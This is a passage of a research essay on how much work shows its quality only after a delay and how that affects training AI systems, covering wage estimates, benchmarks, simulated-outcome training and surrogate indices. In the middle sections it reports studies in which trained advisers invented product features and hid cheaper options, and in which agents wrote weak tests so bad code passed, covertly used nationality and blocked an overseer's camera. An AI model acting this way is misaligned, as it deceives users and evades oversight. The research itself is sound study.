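Nobody appears to have directly measured how much paid work reveals its quality only after a delay. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work. The measures they list cover how exposed jobs are to AI, how far AI could automate or assist them, and how people already use it, but not how long feedback takes. Jaques's time-span came to measure the length of the longest task more than the wait for feedback, and Catalini and colleagues assume their delays instead of measuring them.

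A rough calculation from US wage data suggests that about 9 to 37 per cent of wages are paid for work whose quality is revealed only later. The range is wide because it depends on judgements about how much of each kind of work fits this description, and because "how much work" can mean several things.

### Tasks, wages and value

Suppose a financial adviser has ten regular tasks, and one of them, writing retirement plans, takes up 30 per cent of her paid time. About half of what makes a plan good, such as low fees and correct tax treatment, is visible on delivery, and the other half shows only years later. Tasks with delayed consequences then make up 10 per cent of her tasks and account for 30 per cent of her wages, but only 15 per cent of her wages pay for quality that shows late.

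The last figure is the most useful one, because it doesn't treat a whole task as late when only part of it is. For any set of tasks it is

Σ(w × s) / Σw

where w is the pay for a task and s is the share of the task's value that shows late.

Counting tasks also requires a cut-off, and the answer depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose the late share is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 40 per cent, with an average of 20 per cent. Counting every task with a late share of at least 10 per cent would include three-quarters of tasks, while counting only those above 50 per cent would include none.

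Even the weighted figure measures pay rather than harm. A surveyor paid $500 to inspect a house can miss a crack that costs the buyer $50,000.

### An index of what AI can learn

The closest thing to a measurement is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which covers nearly every occupation in the United States. It estimates how easily a developer could build a setting in which an AI system learns a given task by reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each job.

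The model first decided whether a task needs a physical body. If so, the task scored zero. This happened to 43.9 per cent of the 17,893 tasks that received valid scores. The model gave each of the others a mark from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
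- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how dense and decomposable the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools
- how tangible the output is

The score for a task is

(average mark − 1) / 9 × 100

so a task with straight tens gets 100. Tomei and Klein Teeselink then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to the important ones. Data entry keyers came top with 76, and 47 occupations scored zero.

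Executives had the lowest average score, at 34.2, compared with 37.0 for entry-level staff and 42.9 for mid-level staff. Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute chief executives' low scores to subjective standards of success and to settings that are hard to simulate. Neither requires a long wait, so the low executive average doesn't confirm that strategy takes a long time to judge.

Counting physical tasks as zero distorts the comparison further. Mental health counsellors and similar occupations score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though psychotherapy outcomes are the rubric's example of work that professionals would dispute. This is partly because the zeros lower the median to 28.9, from 56.4 when physical tasks are excluded.

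### Feedback density is not feedback latency

One of the eight dimensions, "feedback density and decomposability", comes close to what we want to measure. A task scores 1 if feedback is rare, delayed and impossible to break into parts, and 10 if it is continuous, immediate and specific to each step. The 10,045 tasks that passed the physical test averaged 5.9, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A quarter of them scored 4 or lower.

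That quarter comes to roughly 2,500 tasks, or 14 per cent of all tasks with valid scores. This figure does not measure the share of work whose quality is revealed late. The scale has no units, so a 4 could mean a week or a decade. The count also gives a microbiologist's task the same weight as a shop assistant's, though the country employs far more shop assistants.

The dimension also combines how quickly feedback arrives with how specific it is. A company that receives a detailed breakdown of its results once a year has slow but specific feedback, while a user's thumbs-up after a conversation is fast but doesn't show which sentence helped. Both might get a middling score for opposite reasons.

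A deeper problem is that the dimension concerns feedback a developer could supply during training, not evidence from the world. Under the rubric, the model should allow for methods that might work within five years, including AI judges and process reward models, which score each step of a piece of work. An AI judge could mark every paragraph of a retirement plan within seconds, but its marks would rest on a prediction of how the client will live at 80, and it would take just as long to find out whether the plan was good.

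Finally, tasks that failed the physical test have no feedback score, so dishwashers and stonemasons both score zero on the index. Yet anyone can see whether a plate is clean, while a badly built wall may stand for several winters before frost opens it up.

### Eight scores that move together

Tomei and Klein Teeselink also used principal component analysis to look for patterns in the eight marks. This method finds the weighted combination of the marks that captures the most variation. If the eight dimensions were unrelated, the best combination would capture about an eighth of the variation. It captured 69.0 per cent, and every dimension had a positive weight. Tasks with good marks on one dimension usually had good marks on most of the others.

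Feedback had the largest weight in that combination, at 0.41. The share of the variation in feedback marks that the combination explains is the square of this weight multiplied by the component's eigenvalue, 5.521:

0.41² × 5.521 ≈ 0.93

Only about 7 per cent of the variation in feedback marks is therefore separate from how suitable a task looks overall for reinforcement learning. A task's feedback mark adds very little information to its overall rating, so the marks are of little use for picking out tasks whose only difficulty is delay.

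There are two possible explanations. In real jobs, slow feedback may usually come with results that are hard to verify and settings that are hard to simulate, as it does in company strategy. Or the language model's overall assessment of each task may have influenced all the marks. The model was given only a job title and a short description, and it produced all eight marks in one response.

The marks for software tools are evidence against the extreme form of the second explanation, that the model simply repeated one mark eight times. They correlated only weakly with the other marks and made up almost all of a second component, which explained another 13.2 per cent of the variation. But tool access is an unusually concrete question, and the model may have been much worse at separating the delay of feedback from the difficulty of checking.

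Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the task scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between models. This agreement doesn't establish that the scores are accurate, because all three models followed the same rubric and could easily have made the same mistake. A better test would compare the scores with measured delays, such as the time between a prescription and the first sign of harm.

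### Benchmarks that grade on delivery

The main benchmarks of AI performance on paid work also leave out quality that shows only later. One excludes tasks that take time to judge, and the other covers a broad range of work but grades only what an expert can see straight away.

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, product designs and building plans. They included only work that graders could evaluate "on the spot". This ruled out search engine optimisation (changing a website so that it appears higher in search results), because a client has to wait to see whether the site moves up.

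This was one of nine criteria that reduced the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to 43. The 21 excluded categories don't show how much work has delayed consequences, because some were removed for involving teamwork, contact with clients or physical labour. Some of the remaining categories also include work whose quality becomes clear only later. For example, a building plan can satisfy the client's brief and still produce a house that overheats every summer.

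Graders compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They took 11.4 minutes on average, for projects that had typically taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Three graders judged each project, with 94.4 per cent agreement.

High agreement was easy to reach because most of the AI work was plainly bad. The best agent in October 2025 completed only 2.5 per cent of projects to the required standard. Almost 36 per cent of the deliverables were incomplete and about 18 per cent had corrupted files, faults that are visible on delivery. Quality that shows only later matters much more once agents produce work that passes inspection, and the systems in that test are now well out of date. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

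*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the economy. Professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of US wages. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and AI systems, spending over an hour on each comparison.

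A grader can find a wrong calculation or a missing section in an hour, but has to predict whether the client will still be glad of the advice in five years. Two experts agreed on only 71 per cent of comparisons, even though they were judging documents already in front of them.

Each GDPval task is also a single request that includes all the necessary information. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what the task is, and that the benchmark leaves out work that depends on communication or unwritten knowledge. The benchmark can't show what happens when an early misunderstanding affects ten later decisions, as it did for the baker with £100,000.

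The best AI system in their test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Several newer generations have since replaced it. But the follow-on tasks in Patel and colleagues' experiment showed that equal ratings on delivery are not evidence that the work will prove equally good later.

### What a maintenance bill can show

Software companies often record what they spend on maintenance, but most of that spending may have nothing to do with how well the programmers did their original work. The records may therefore not be a direct measure of quality that shows up late.

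Suppose a company spends $1 million building a program and $1.5 million changing it over the next ten years, so maintenance is 60 per cent of the total cost. If awkward code added a quarter to the effort of every change, the same changes to tidy code would have cost $1.2 million. The bad design therefore cost the company $300,000, or 12 per cent of the total. The other $1.2 million of maintenance paid for changes that users came to want or that the surrounding technology required.

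Sawada and colleagues' records are consistent with this, since bug fixes were only a small part of the later changes to the files they followed. The measured share of maintenance also depends on how changes are classified. If the company in the example classifies half of the later changes as new development, its maintenance share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, even though the work is the same.

A maintenance share can also understate the effect of code quality. If the code is so bad that the company abandons it after a year, the maintenance bill is tiny. The effect is how much less the later work would have cost, and how much longer the program would have lasted, if the programmers had written it better. Measuring that requires comparing good and bad versions, as in the follow-on experiments, rather than adding up maintenance costs from the accounts.

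### An estimate from US wages

There is no direct measurement, but wage data can put limits on the answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 with average pay of $69,770, or about $10.85 trillion a year in total. The table multiplies each group's pay by a low and a high guess at the share of its work's value that becomes clear only later. These guesses are judgements made for this calculation and don't come from a published source.

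"Late" here means the evidence takes more than three months to appear. A fault that a competent inspector could have found on delivery doesn't count, even if the customer discovers it years later.

| Occupation group | Annual pay ($ billion) | Low share | High share | Low amount ($ billion) | High amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1,617 | 20% | 60% | 323 | 970 |
| Business and financial | 1,003 | 10% | 40% | 100 | 401 |
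| Computing and mathematics | 632 | 15% | 50% | 95 | 316 |
| Architecture and engineering | 280 | 20% | 60% | 56 | 168 |
| Science | 139 | 30% | 80% | 42 | 111 |
| Education and libraries | 615 | 20% | 70% | 123 | 430 |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 1,065 | 10% | 40% | 107 | 426 |
| Construction and extraction | 418 | 10% | 40% | 42 | 167 |
| The other 14 groups together | 5,080 | 2% | 20% | 102 | 1,016 |
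| Total (rounded) | 10,849 | 9% | 37% | 990 | 4,010 |

For management, for example, the low amount is 11.13 million jobs × $145,260 × 20 per cent, or $323 billion.

The range for managers is wide because the group includes very different jobs. Chief executives, whose strategies can take years to judge, receive only about 3 per cent of the group's pay. General and operations managers receive 29 per cent. Much of their work, such as filling shifts and keeping to a budget, can be judged within weeks, but it may take much longer to tell whether the staff they hire and train are good.

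Other groups are just as mixed. Software developers earn about 40 per cent of the pay in computing and mathematics, and much of the value of their code may depend on later changes. Computer support specialists earn about 10 per cent, and their customers usually know at once whether the computer works. The upper figure for teachers is high because an end-of-term exam can miss what students retain, as the studies at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi suggested. The upper figure for scientists is the highest because a sound result may take decades to prove important.

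The occupations people usually cite as examples of delayed quality account for a small share of wages. Chief executives and personal financial advisers together earn less than 1 per cent of all wages in these data. Most of the total comes from common jobs in which only part of the value appears later.

### Late faults in building and nursing

The estimate would be lower if it left out physical work, as the index of Tomei and Klein Teeselink does, but physical work also has faults that show up late. A builder can leave insulation out of a wall, or lay a flat roof that leaks after its third winter. Whether such a fault is found late depends partly on when someone looks. An inspector can see that insulation is missing before the plasterer covers the wall, but after that the owner may not suspect anything until several heating bills have arrived.

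The low figure for construction, 10 per cent, assumes that inspectors check most work while it is still visible. The high figure, 40 per cent, includes more problems that no inspection would reveal, such as materials ageing badly or the ground moving.

Many nursing mistakes, unlike builders' mistakes, show quickly. A patient who gets the wrong dose may react within minutes. Other parts of the job take longer to judge. Teaching someone with diabetes to look after their feet, for example, may prevent an amputation ten years later. The 3.4 million registered nurses together earn about $345 billion, roughly a third of the pay in the health group. The group's high figure of 40 per cent would follow if 20 per cent of the value of nurses' work and 50 per cent of the value of everyone else's showed late.

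Counting construction and nursing as zero would lower the high estimate by about 2 percentage points. Excluding all physical work would lower it further, because the last row of the table also includes car mechanics, factory workers and many others.

### What moves the result most

The last row affects the total most. It covers nearly half of all wages, so raising its late share from 2 to 20 per cent adds 8.4 points to the total. The full range for managers adds 6.0 points, and the range for every other group adds less than 3.

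The row contains cooks, drivers, cashiers and clerks, whose employers can judge most of their work the same day. It also contains lawyers, whose contracts may go untested until a dispute, and social workers, whose decisions can affect a child for life. Splitting the row into its 14 groups would improve the estimate more than thinking further about executives or scientists would.

The low guesses are probably not all correct, and neither are the high ones. If the errors in the nine rows were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would narrow to about 17 to 29 per cent. But one person's view of what counts as late affects every row in the same direction, so the wider range is safer. The figures also depend on the cut-off. A cut-off of one week would raise most of them, and a cut-off of one year would lower them.

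The wage data add smaller errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out many bonuses and the self-employed, who include many builders and some doctors. It also converts hourly pay to annual pay by assuming 2,080 hours a year, which overstates the earnings of part-time staff. If this overstatement inflated the last row by a quarter, correcting it would change the estimate only from 9–37 per cent to 10–39 per cent.

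Researchers could start measuring this directly without much difficulty. They could take a sample of O*NET tasks, ask experienced workers how long a typical serious mistake stays hidden, and check some of the answers against company records. Putka and colleagues recommend that O*NET consider as many as 16 new indices of AI's impact, and feedback latency could be another. They also warn that studies based on task lists overlook how people adapt and contribute beyond their assigned tasks. Those contributions may include some whose value is slowest to appear, such as the hour a nurse spends helping a new colleague who will treat patients for the next 30 years.

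## What does the delay cost an AI system in training?

Developers who want an AI system to do work with delayed consequences can train it on immediate ratings, on real outcomes once they arrive, or on simulated outcomes. Most still use immediate ratings, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes.

### Advice in simulated shops

Liang and colleagues compared immediate ratings with simulated outcomes in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and a choice of online courses. Two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, acted as advisers. In each conversation, the adviser could see the prices and eight features of three options, but the customer had to ask about the features. Some entries left a feature unspecified, so the adviser could invent an answer. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the service.

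They scored the customer's true utility by what the customer bought:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something without the required feature
- for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, one at $1,860 and the other at $1,438. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. A third set cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. An adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that it also had 8K, and the customer bought it.

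As training on immediate ratings continued, the shop's customers became more satisfied, but their true utility fell below zero. To train on simulated outcomes instead, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked 8K, before the customer rated the service. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a five-point scale.

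| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by the large model | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the adviser's own model | 4.0 | 0.12 |

At a utility of −0.71, between 71 and 86 per cent of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. They would have done better to ignore the adviser and buy nothing. These figures come from the common form of RLHF, which uses a separate reward model. A simpler method that trains directly on the comparisons did less harm, with a utility of −0.51.

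The 0.18 is a large improvement, but it is only modestly above the 0 scored by a customer who buys nothing. Some shops stocked no suitable product, so even a perfect adviser would have averaged less than 1.

The restaurant and course advisers, both based on Llama-3-8B, followed the same pattern. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on simulated outcomes raised utility. The effects extended beyond the training task to a question-answering test for invented facts. Llama-3-8B scored 41 per cent on it before training, 38 per cent after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 52 per cent after training on simulated outcomes there.

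### What people thought after learning the outcome

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated customers with 200 people recruited online. Half used a shopping adviser trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on simulated outcomes, both versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants first rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

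| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' first ratings were too similar to tell them apart. A customer's first rating had no significant correlation with true utility for the adviser trained on immediate ratings, but it did correlate significantly for the other adviser, whose more satisfied customers tended to have bought something more suitable.

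The differences in the last three rows are far too large to be chance variation between participants. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with answers generated in advance, so 100 people per adviser provide less evidence than 100 separate conversations would. Participants also spent about five minutes on the task and did not use their own money. They learned the outcome from a message on the screen, whereas someone who buys a real television might take weeks to notice a missing feature, or never notice it.

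In a separate check of ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human participants every time. With so few scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of a perfect score.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

An adviser can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't influence a simulator that isn't given the conversation. The simulator can still be wrong about the television, but not because of anything the adviser said.

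Suppose customers give +1 for a suitable television and −1 for an unsuitable one, and the simulator gets a random 10 per cent of televisions wrong. Suitable televisions then earn 0.8 on average and unsuitable ones −0.8. Honest advice still earns more than a lie that sells the wrong set. If the simulator is wrong at random with probability e, the gap between the two averages is

2 × (1 − 2e)

so the reward favours suitable televisions until the simulator is wrong half the time. This may be why the adviser's own small model worked almost as well as the large one, even though it simulated outcomes less accurately.

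The argument fails if the errors follow a pattern. A simulator whose only market data came from a long boom would reward advice to borrow money and buy shares. The adviser would only have to learn which kinds of advice the simulator overrates, not persuade it of anything.

An accurate simulation can also leave out the relevant comparison. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $950 and one at $770. An adviser trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 machine, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome covered only that machine, so it would have shown a satisfied owner with adjustable racks. Like the car owner whose garage replaced a whole engine unnecessarily, this customer had no way of learning that a cheaper option would have worked. Utility rose further when Liang and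 colleagues showed the simulated customers the facts about every option, but real customers rarely get those facts.

The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers the first N + 1 steps after the advice, it can misjudge the difference in value between two advisers by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and γ is the weight that reduces the value of later steps. With monthly steps and γ at 0.99, a simulation of one year could miss up to 89 per cent of the largest possible difference. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 19 simulated years. Shopping is an easy case because one look at the television settles the question. For a retirement plan, the simulator has to predict decades of markets, health and family life.

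Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes is risky for agents that take many steps, because an early step can set up later cheating. In their loan experiment, for example, an agent learned to hint at nationality. Liang and colleagues' experiments don't test this problem, because their shopping adviser gave its advice and the customer then acted alone.

Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024) are far smaller than today's leading models, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a current model. A stronger model might lie less to begin with, or lie more convincingly. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) extends the idea by simulating the wider social consequences of an answer, and reports that training on these simulated consequences substantially improved alignment. It was a proof of concept and also relied on language models to predict the consequences.

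### How much waiting costs

Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but the system has to keep making decisions while it waits for them. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies how much this delay increases regret, the difference between the reward a learner received and the reward it would have received by always making the best fixed choice.

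Suppose a clinic's AI system assigns one new patient a week to one of two exercise plans and learns a year later whether the plan worked. If the success rates of the plans never change, the delay only adds to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse plan i is than the best plan, and Gᵢ is the largest number of plan i's results that the clinic is waiting for at any time. If one plan works 10 percentage points less often than the other, the extra loss from the delay is at most 0.1 × 52, or about five successes. The clinic has this loss only once, whether it continues for ten years or fifty, because old results remain useful.

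Waiting costs much more if the success rates can change in any way at all. To handle this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its last result before it makes another decision. The clinic would need 53 copies. Over ten years it would see 520 patients, so each copy would learn from only about ten. If f(n) is the regret guarantee for n decisions without delay, the guarantee with a delay of d becomes

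(d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1))

Without delay, a typical guarantee grows with √(Kn), where K is the number of options. Ignoring constant factors, the figure for the clinic is about 32 successes without delay and 235 with it, about seven times as large.

These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues did not prove that the multiplication was unavoidable when a learner sees only the results of its own choices. Later methods do better. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of √((K + d)n), again ignoring smaller factors, which reduces the clinic's figure from 235 to about 168, still five times the figure without delay.

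In the worst case, the world changes as fast as results arrive. Vernade, György and Mann (2020) point out in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* that if everything changes abruptly at intervals equal to the delay, each result is obsolete when it arrives and the system can't learn anything from it.

### Results for a model nobody uses

AI development comes close to that case. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the leading model will typically have changed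 about seven times before the first outcome is known.

A single developer may replace its models less often than the leading model changes, because the lead passes between companies. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five successors by the following April, counting the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. The first one-year outcomes of GPT-5's advice could not have arrived until August 2026. By then, GPT-5.5 Pro was 11 points ahead of GPT-5 on the index. Epoch AI finds that the leading models gain 14 points a year, so that gap is most of a year's progress.

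Corrections that build on one another also take much longer when outcomes are delayed. Suppose each round of training removes half of a model's bad advice, and the developer must see the results of one round before starting the next. Reducing bad advice from 16 per cent to 1 per cent then takes four rounds, or four years if each round's outcomes take a year to appear. Weekly ratings would shorten this to about a month, if they identified bad advice correctly.

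The developer could start a new trial every week and, after the first year, receive results every week. The developer would then have more data, but each result would still be about the model as it was a year earlier.

Old outcomes are still partly useful. If clients who kept all their savings in their employer's shares did badly, that is a reason for any model to advise against it. Old outcomes are less useful for finding a new model's particular mistakes, such as forgetting a client's debts halfway through a conversation. How a retirement plan turns out depends more on the client and the economy than on which model wrote it, so developers might get more from real outcomes by using them to correct a simulator, and then using the simulator to train each new model.

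### What myopic training fails to teach

Myopic training avoids the wait by giving a step no credit for what happens later. The table shows how this would affect five abilities, first when training uses ratings of the present step alone and then when it uses an expert's forecast of how useful the step will be. The entries follow from how the training works and are not measurements.

| Ability | Ratings of the present step | With an expert's forecast |
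|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis clearly | Taught | Taught |
| Asking about rent before drawing up a shop's budget | Not taught if questions annoy the user | Taught |
| Writing code that is easy to extend | Barely taught | Taught for the changes the expert expects |
| Choosing the better of two drugs that experts rate equally | Not taught | Not taught |
| Following a good strategy that experts think is a mistake | Not taught | Not taught |

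A model may still have some of these abilities from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training only rewards predicting the next word or word fragment. A model that has read thousands of business plans may ask about rent without being rewarded for it. Myopic training also doesn't limit a system to what its overseer could do, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced.

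Farquhar and colleagues used simple tasks to test what an agent loses when its training is short-sighted, or myopic. In one task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. Myopic training removed this incentive because it didn't reward tests for making the later code easier to write. The myopically trained agent earned a lower reward but wrote better code, as judged by thorough tests it never saw.

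The loan experiment gave a similar result. The applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time. The myopic agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, while the ordinary agent scored higher only because it used nationality covertly. In both experiments, then, the reward lost through myopic training came from cheating.

In the grid with the hole and the camera, Farquhar and colleagues varied both the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts and the number of future steps that counted towards the reward. With accurate forecasts, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed a block into the hole and left the camera alone. With poor forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with very noisy forecasts, some intermediate number of steps produced good work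 without cheating, but the researchers could find that number only because they knew what cheating looked like in this task.

The two language-model experiments had only two steps each, and the grid experiment used a toy environment. Nobody has measured how much less capable myopic training would make a system at a month-long software project or a year of financial advice, where far more of the value comes from groundwork.

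Early signs of quality could reduce the loss. A reviewer can reward code for handling an invented follow-on request, or a doctor can reward advice for lowering blood pressure within a month. Esposito and colleagues calculate how much these signs can help a learner that also receives the final outcome later. In the clinic, suppose each patient's early response falls into one of four categories. If each category leads to success at a stable rate, the clinic's regret in a changing world falls from about 168 successes to about 56, because it no longer has to wait a year to notice that a plan has stopped working. If the link between the early response and the final outcome can change in any way, the early response doesn't reduce the regret.

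## Can an early proxy stand in for the late outcome?

An early proxy, or surrogate, is useful only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the delayed outcome. A strong correlation between the proxy and the outcome doesn't guarantee this. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but the drugs that suppressed them in the arrhythmia trial killed patients.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. For people whose proxy we already know, learning who got the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

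P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

If blood pressure met this condition as a proxy for stroke, two people with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them had reached that pressure by taking a tablet.

### How a good predictor gets the sign wrong

Suppose old records show that 5 per cent of people with normal blood pressure have a stroke within ten years, compared with 15 per cent of people with high blood pressure. A trial gives 1,000 people a new tablet and 1,000 people a placebo. The tablet lowers blood pressure, but it also damages blood vessels, which adds 6 percentage points to the stroke risk of everyone who takes it.

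| | Placebo | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| People with normal blood pressure | 400 | 800 |
| Strokes among them | 20 (5%) | 88 (11%) |
| People with high blood pressure | 600 | 200 |
| Strokes among them | 90 (15%) | 42 (21%) |
| All strokes | 110 | 130 |
| Strokes forecast from blood pressure | 110 | 70 |

Based on blood pressure, we would expect 40 fewer strokes with the tablet, but there are 20 more. Blood pressure still predicts strokes in both groups. Prentice's condition fails because, among people with normal blood pressure, those who took the tablet have more than twice the risk of stroke of those who didn't.

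A proxy can also mislead even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose people with a lot of free time watch more films this month and are also more likely to keep their subscription next year. In old data, heavy viewing will predict renewal. If a streaming company makes the next film start automatically, people may watch so much that they tire of the service and cancel. The old data would wrongly predict more renewals, because the correlation came from free time, which the company didn't record.

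### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures, which together may capture more of a treatment's effect than any one of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Find old records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. They don't have to show who received a treatment.
2. Use them to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from people's characteristics at the start. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
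3. Take the same early measures in the new trial and calculate each person's index.
4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. In old records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one 0.6 points higher. If a trial of smaller classes raises mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the forecast is

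(0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 3) = 3.8 percentage points

The forecast is right, apart from sampling error, if three assumptions hold. The trial must assign people to groups at random, or in a way that researchers can adjust for. The early measures must together meet Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome the same way in the trial as in the old records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

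Nobody can check Prentice's condition with these data alone, because the old records leave out the treatment and the new trial doesn't yet have the outcome. Smaller classes might help pupils in ways that test scores miss, such as improving their behaviour. Researchers have to argue that such effects are small or try the method on a trial that has already finished.

### Nine years of job training

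Athey and colleagues tested whether an early proxy could stand in for the late outcome using GAIN, a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

To see whether they could have forecast this, the researchers set aside the late results from Riverside. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measures were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare payments.

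| Early data used | Average effect on employment so far | Forecast of the nine-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With 18 months of data, the forecast was only 0.3 points too low. Anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have expected nearly twice the true benefit. The forecast for quarterly earnings was also close, at $239 against a measured $249.

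The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, which makes the task easier. But the figures imply an average effect of 5.0 points over the remaining seven and a half years, and the actual effect was 5.3. The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the measured effect has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.0 to 8.8 points.

Because this trial had finished, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. Among people with the same records for the first three months, those in the programme later had employment rates 5.2 points higher, so three months of data clearly failed Prentice's condition. With 18 months of records, the difference fell to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

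Comparability failed even with 18 months of data, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. This doesn't necessarily make the forecast wrong, since subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels a shortfall that is the same for everyone.

Without the assumption that Prentice's condition holds, the same 18 months of data would be consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The forecast's precision therefore comes mostly from that assumption. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers have evidence for the assumption before relying on it.

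### Two weeks at Netflix

Online companies can test proxies on a much larger scale because they run thousands of A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a service. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared forecasts from the first 14 days with results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The index they used for these forecasts included only early values of the outcome itself.

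They report that the two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. But 79 per cent of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have been right that often. The reported figure also looks slightly high, because the index found no significant effect for 86.5 per cent of versions, and the 7.5-point gap between those two shares means the methods can't have agreed more than 92.5 per cent of the time.

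Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 per cent were also significantly better after 63 days, and none were significantly worse. But Netflix would have launched only 65 per cent of the versions that it would have launched based on the longer test. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 per cent more tests, and two-week tests would leave room for up to four times as many tests.

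Two months is shorter than most waits in medicine or finance, and the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average. The test shows that proxies can work well for small changes to a familiar product when the outcome is an average that includes the days already measured.

### Cancer drugs approved on an early measure

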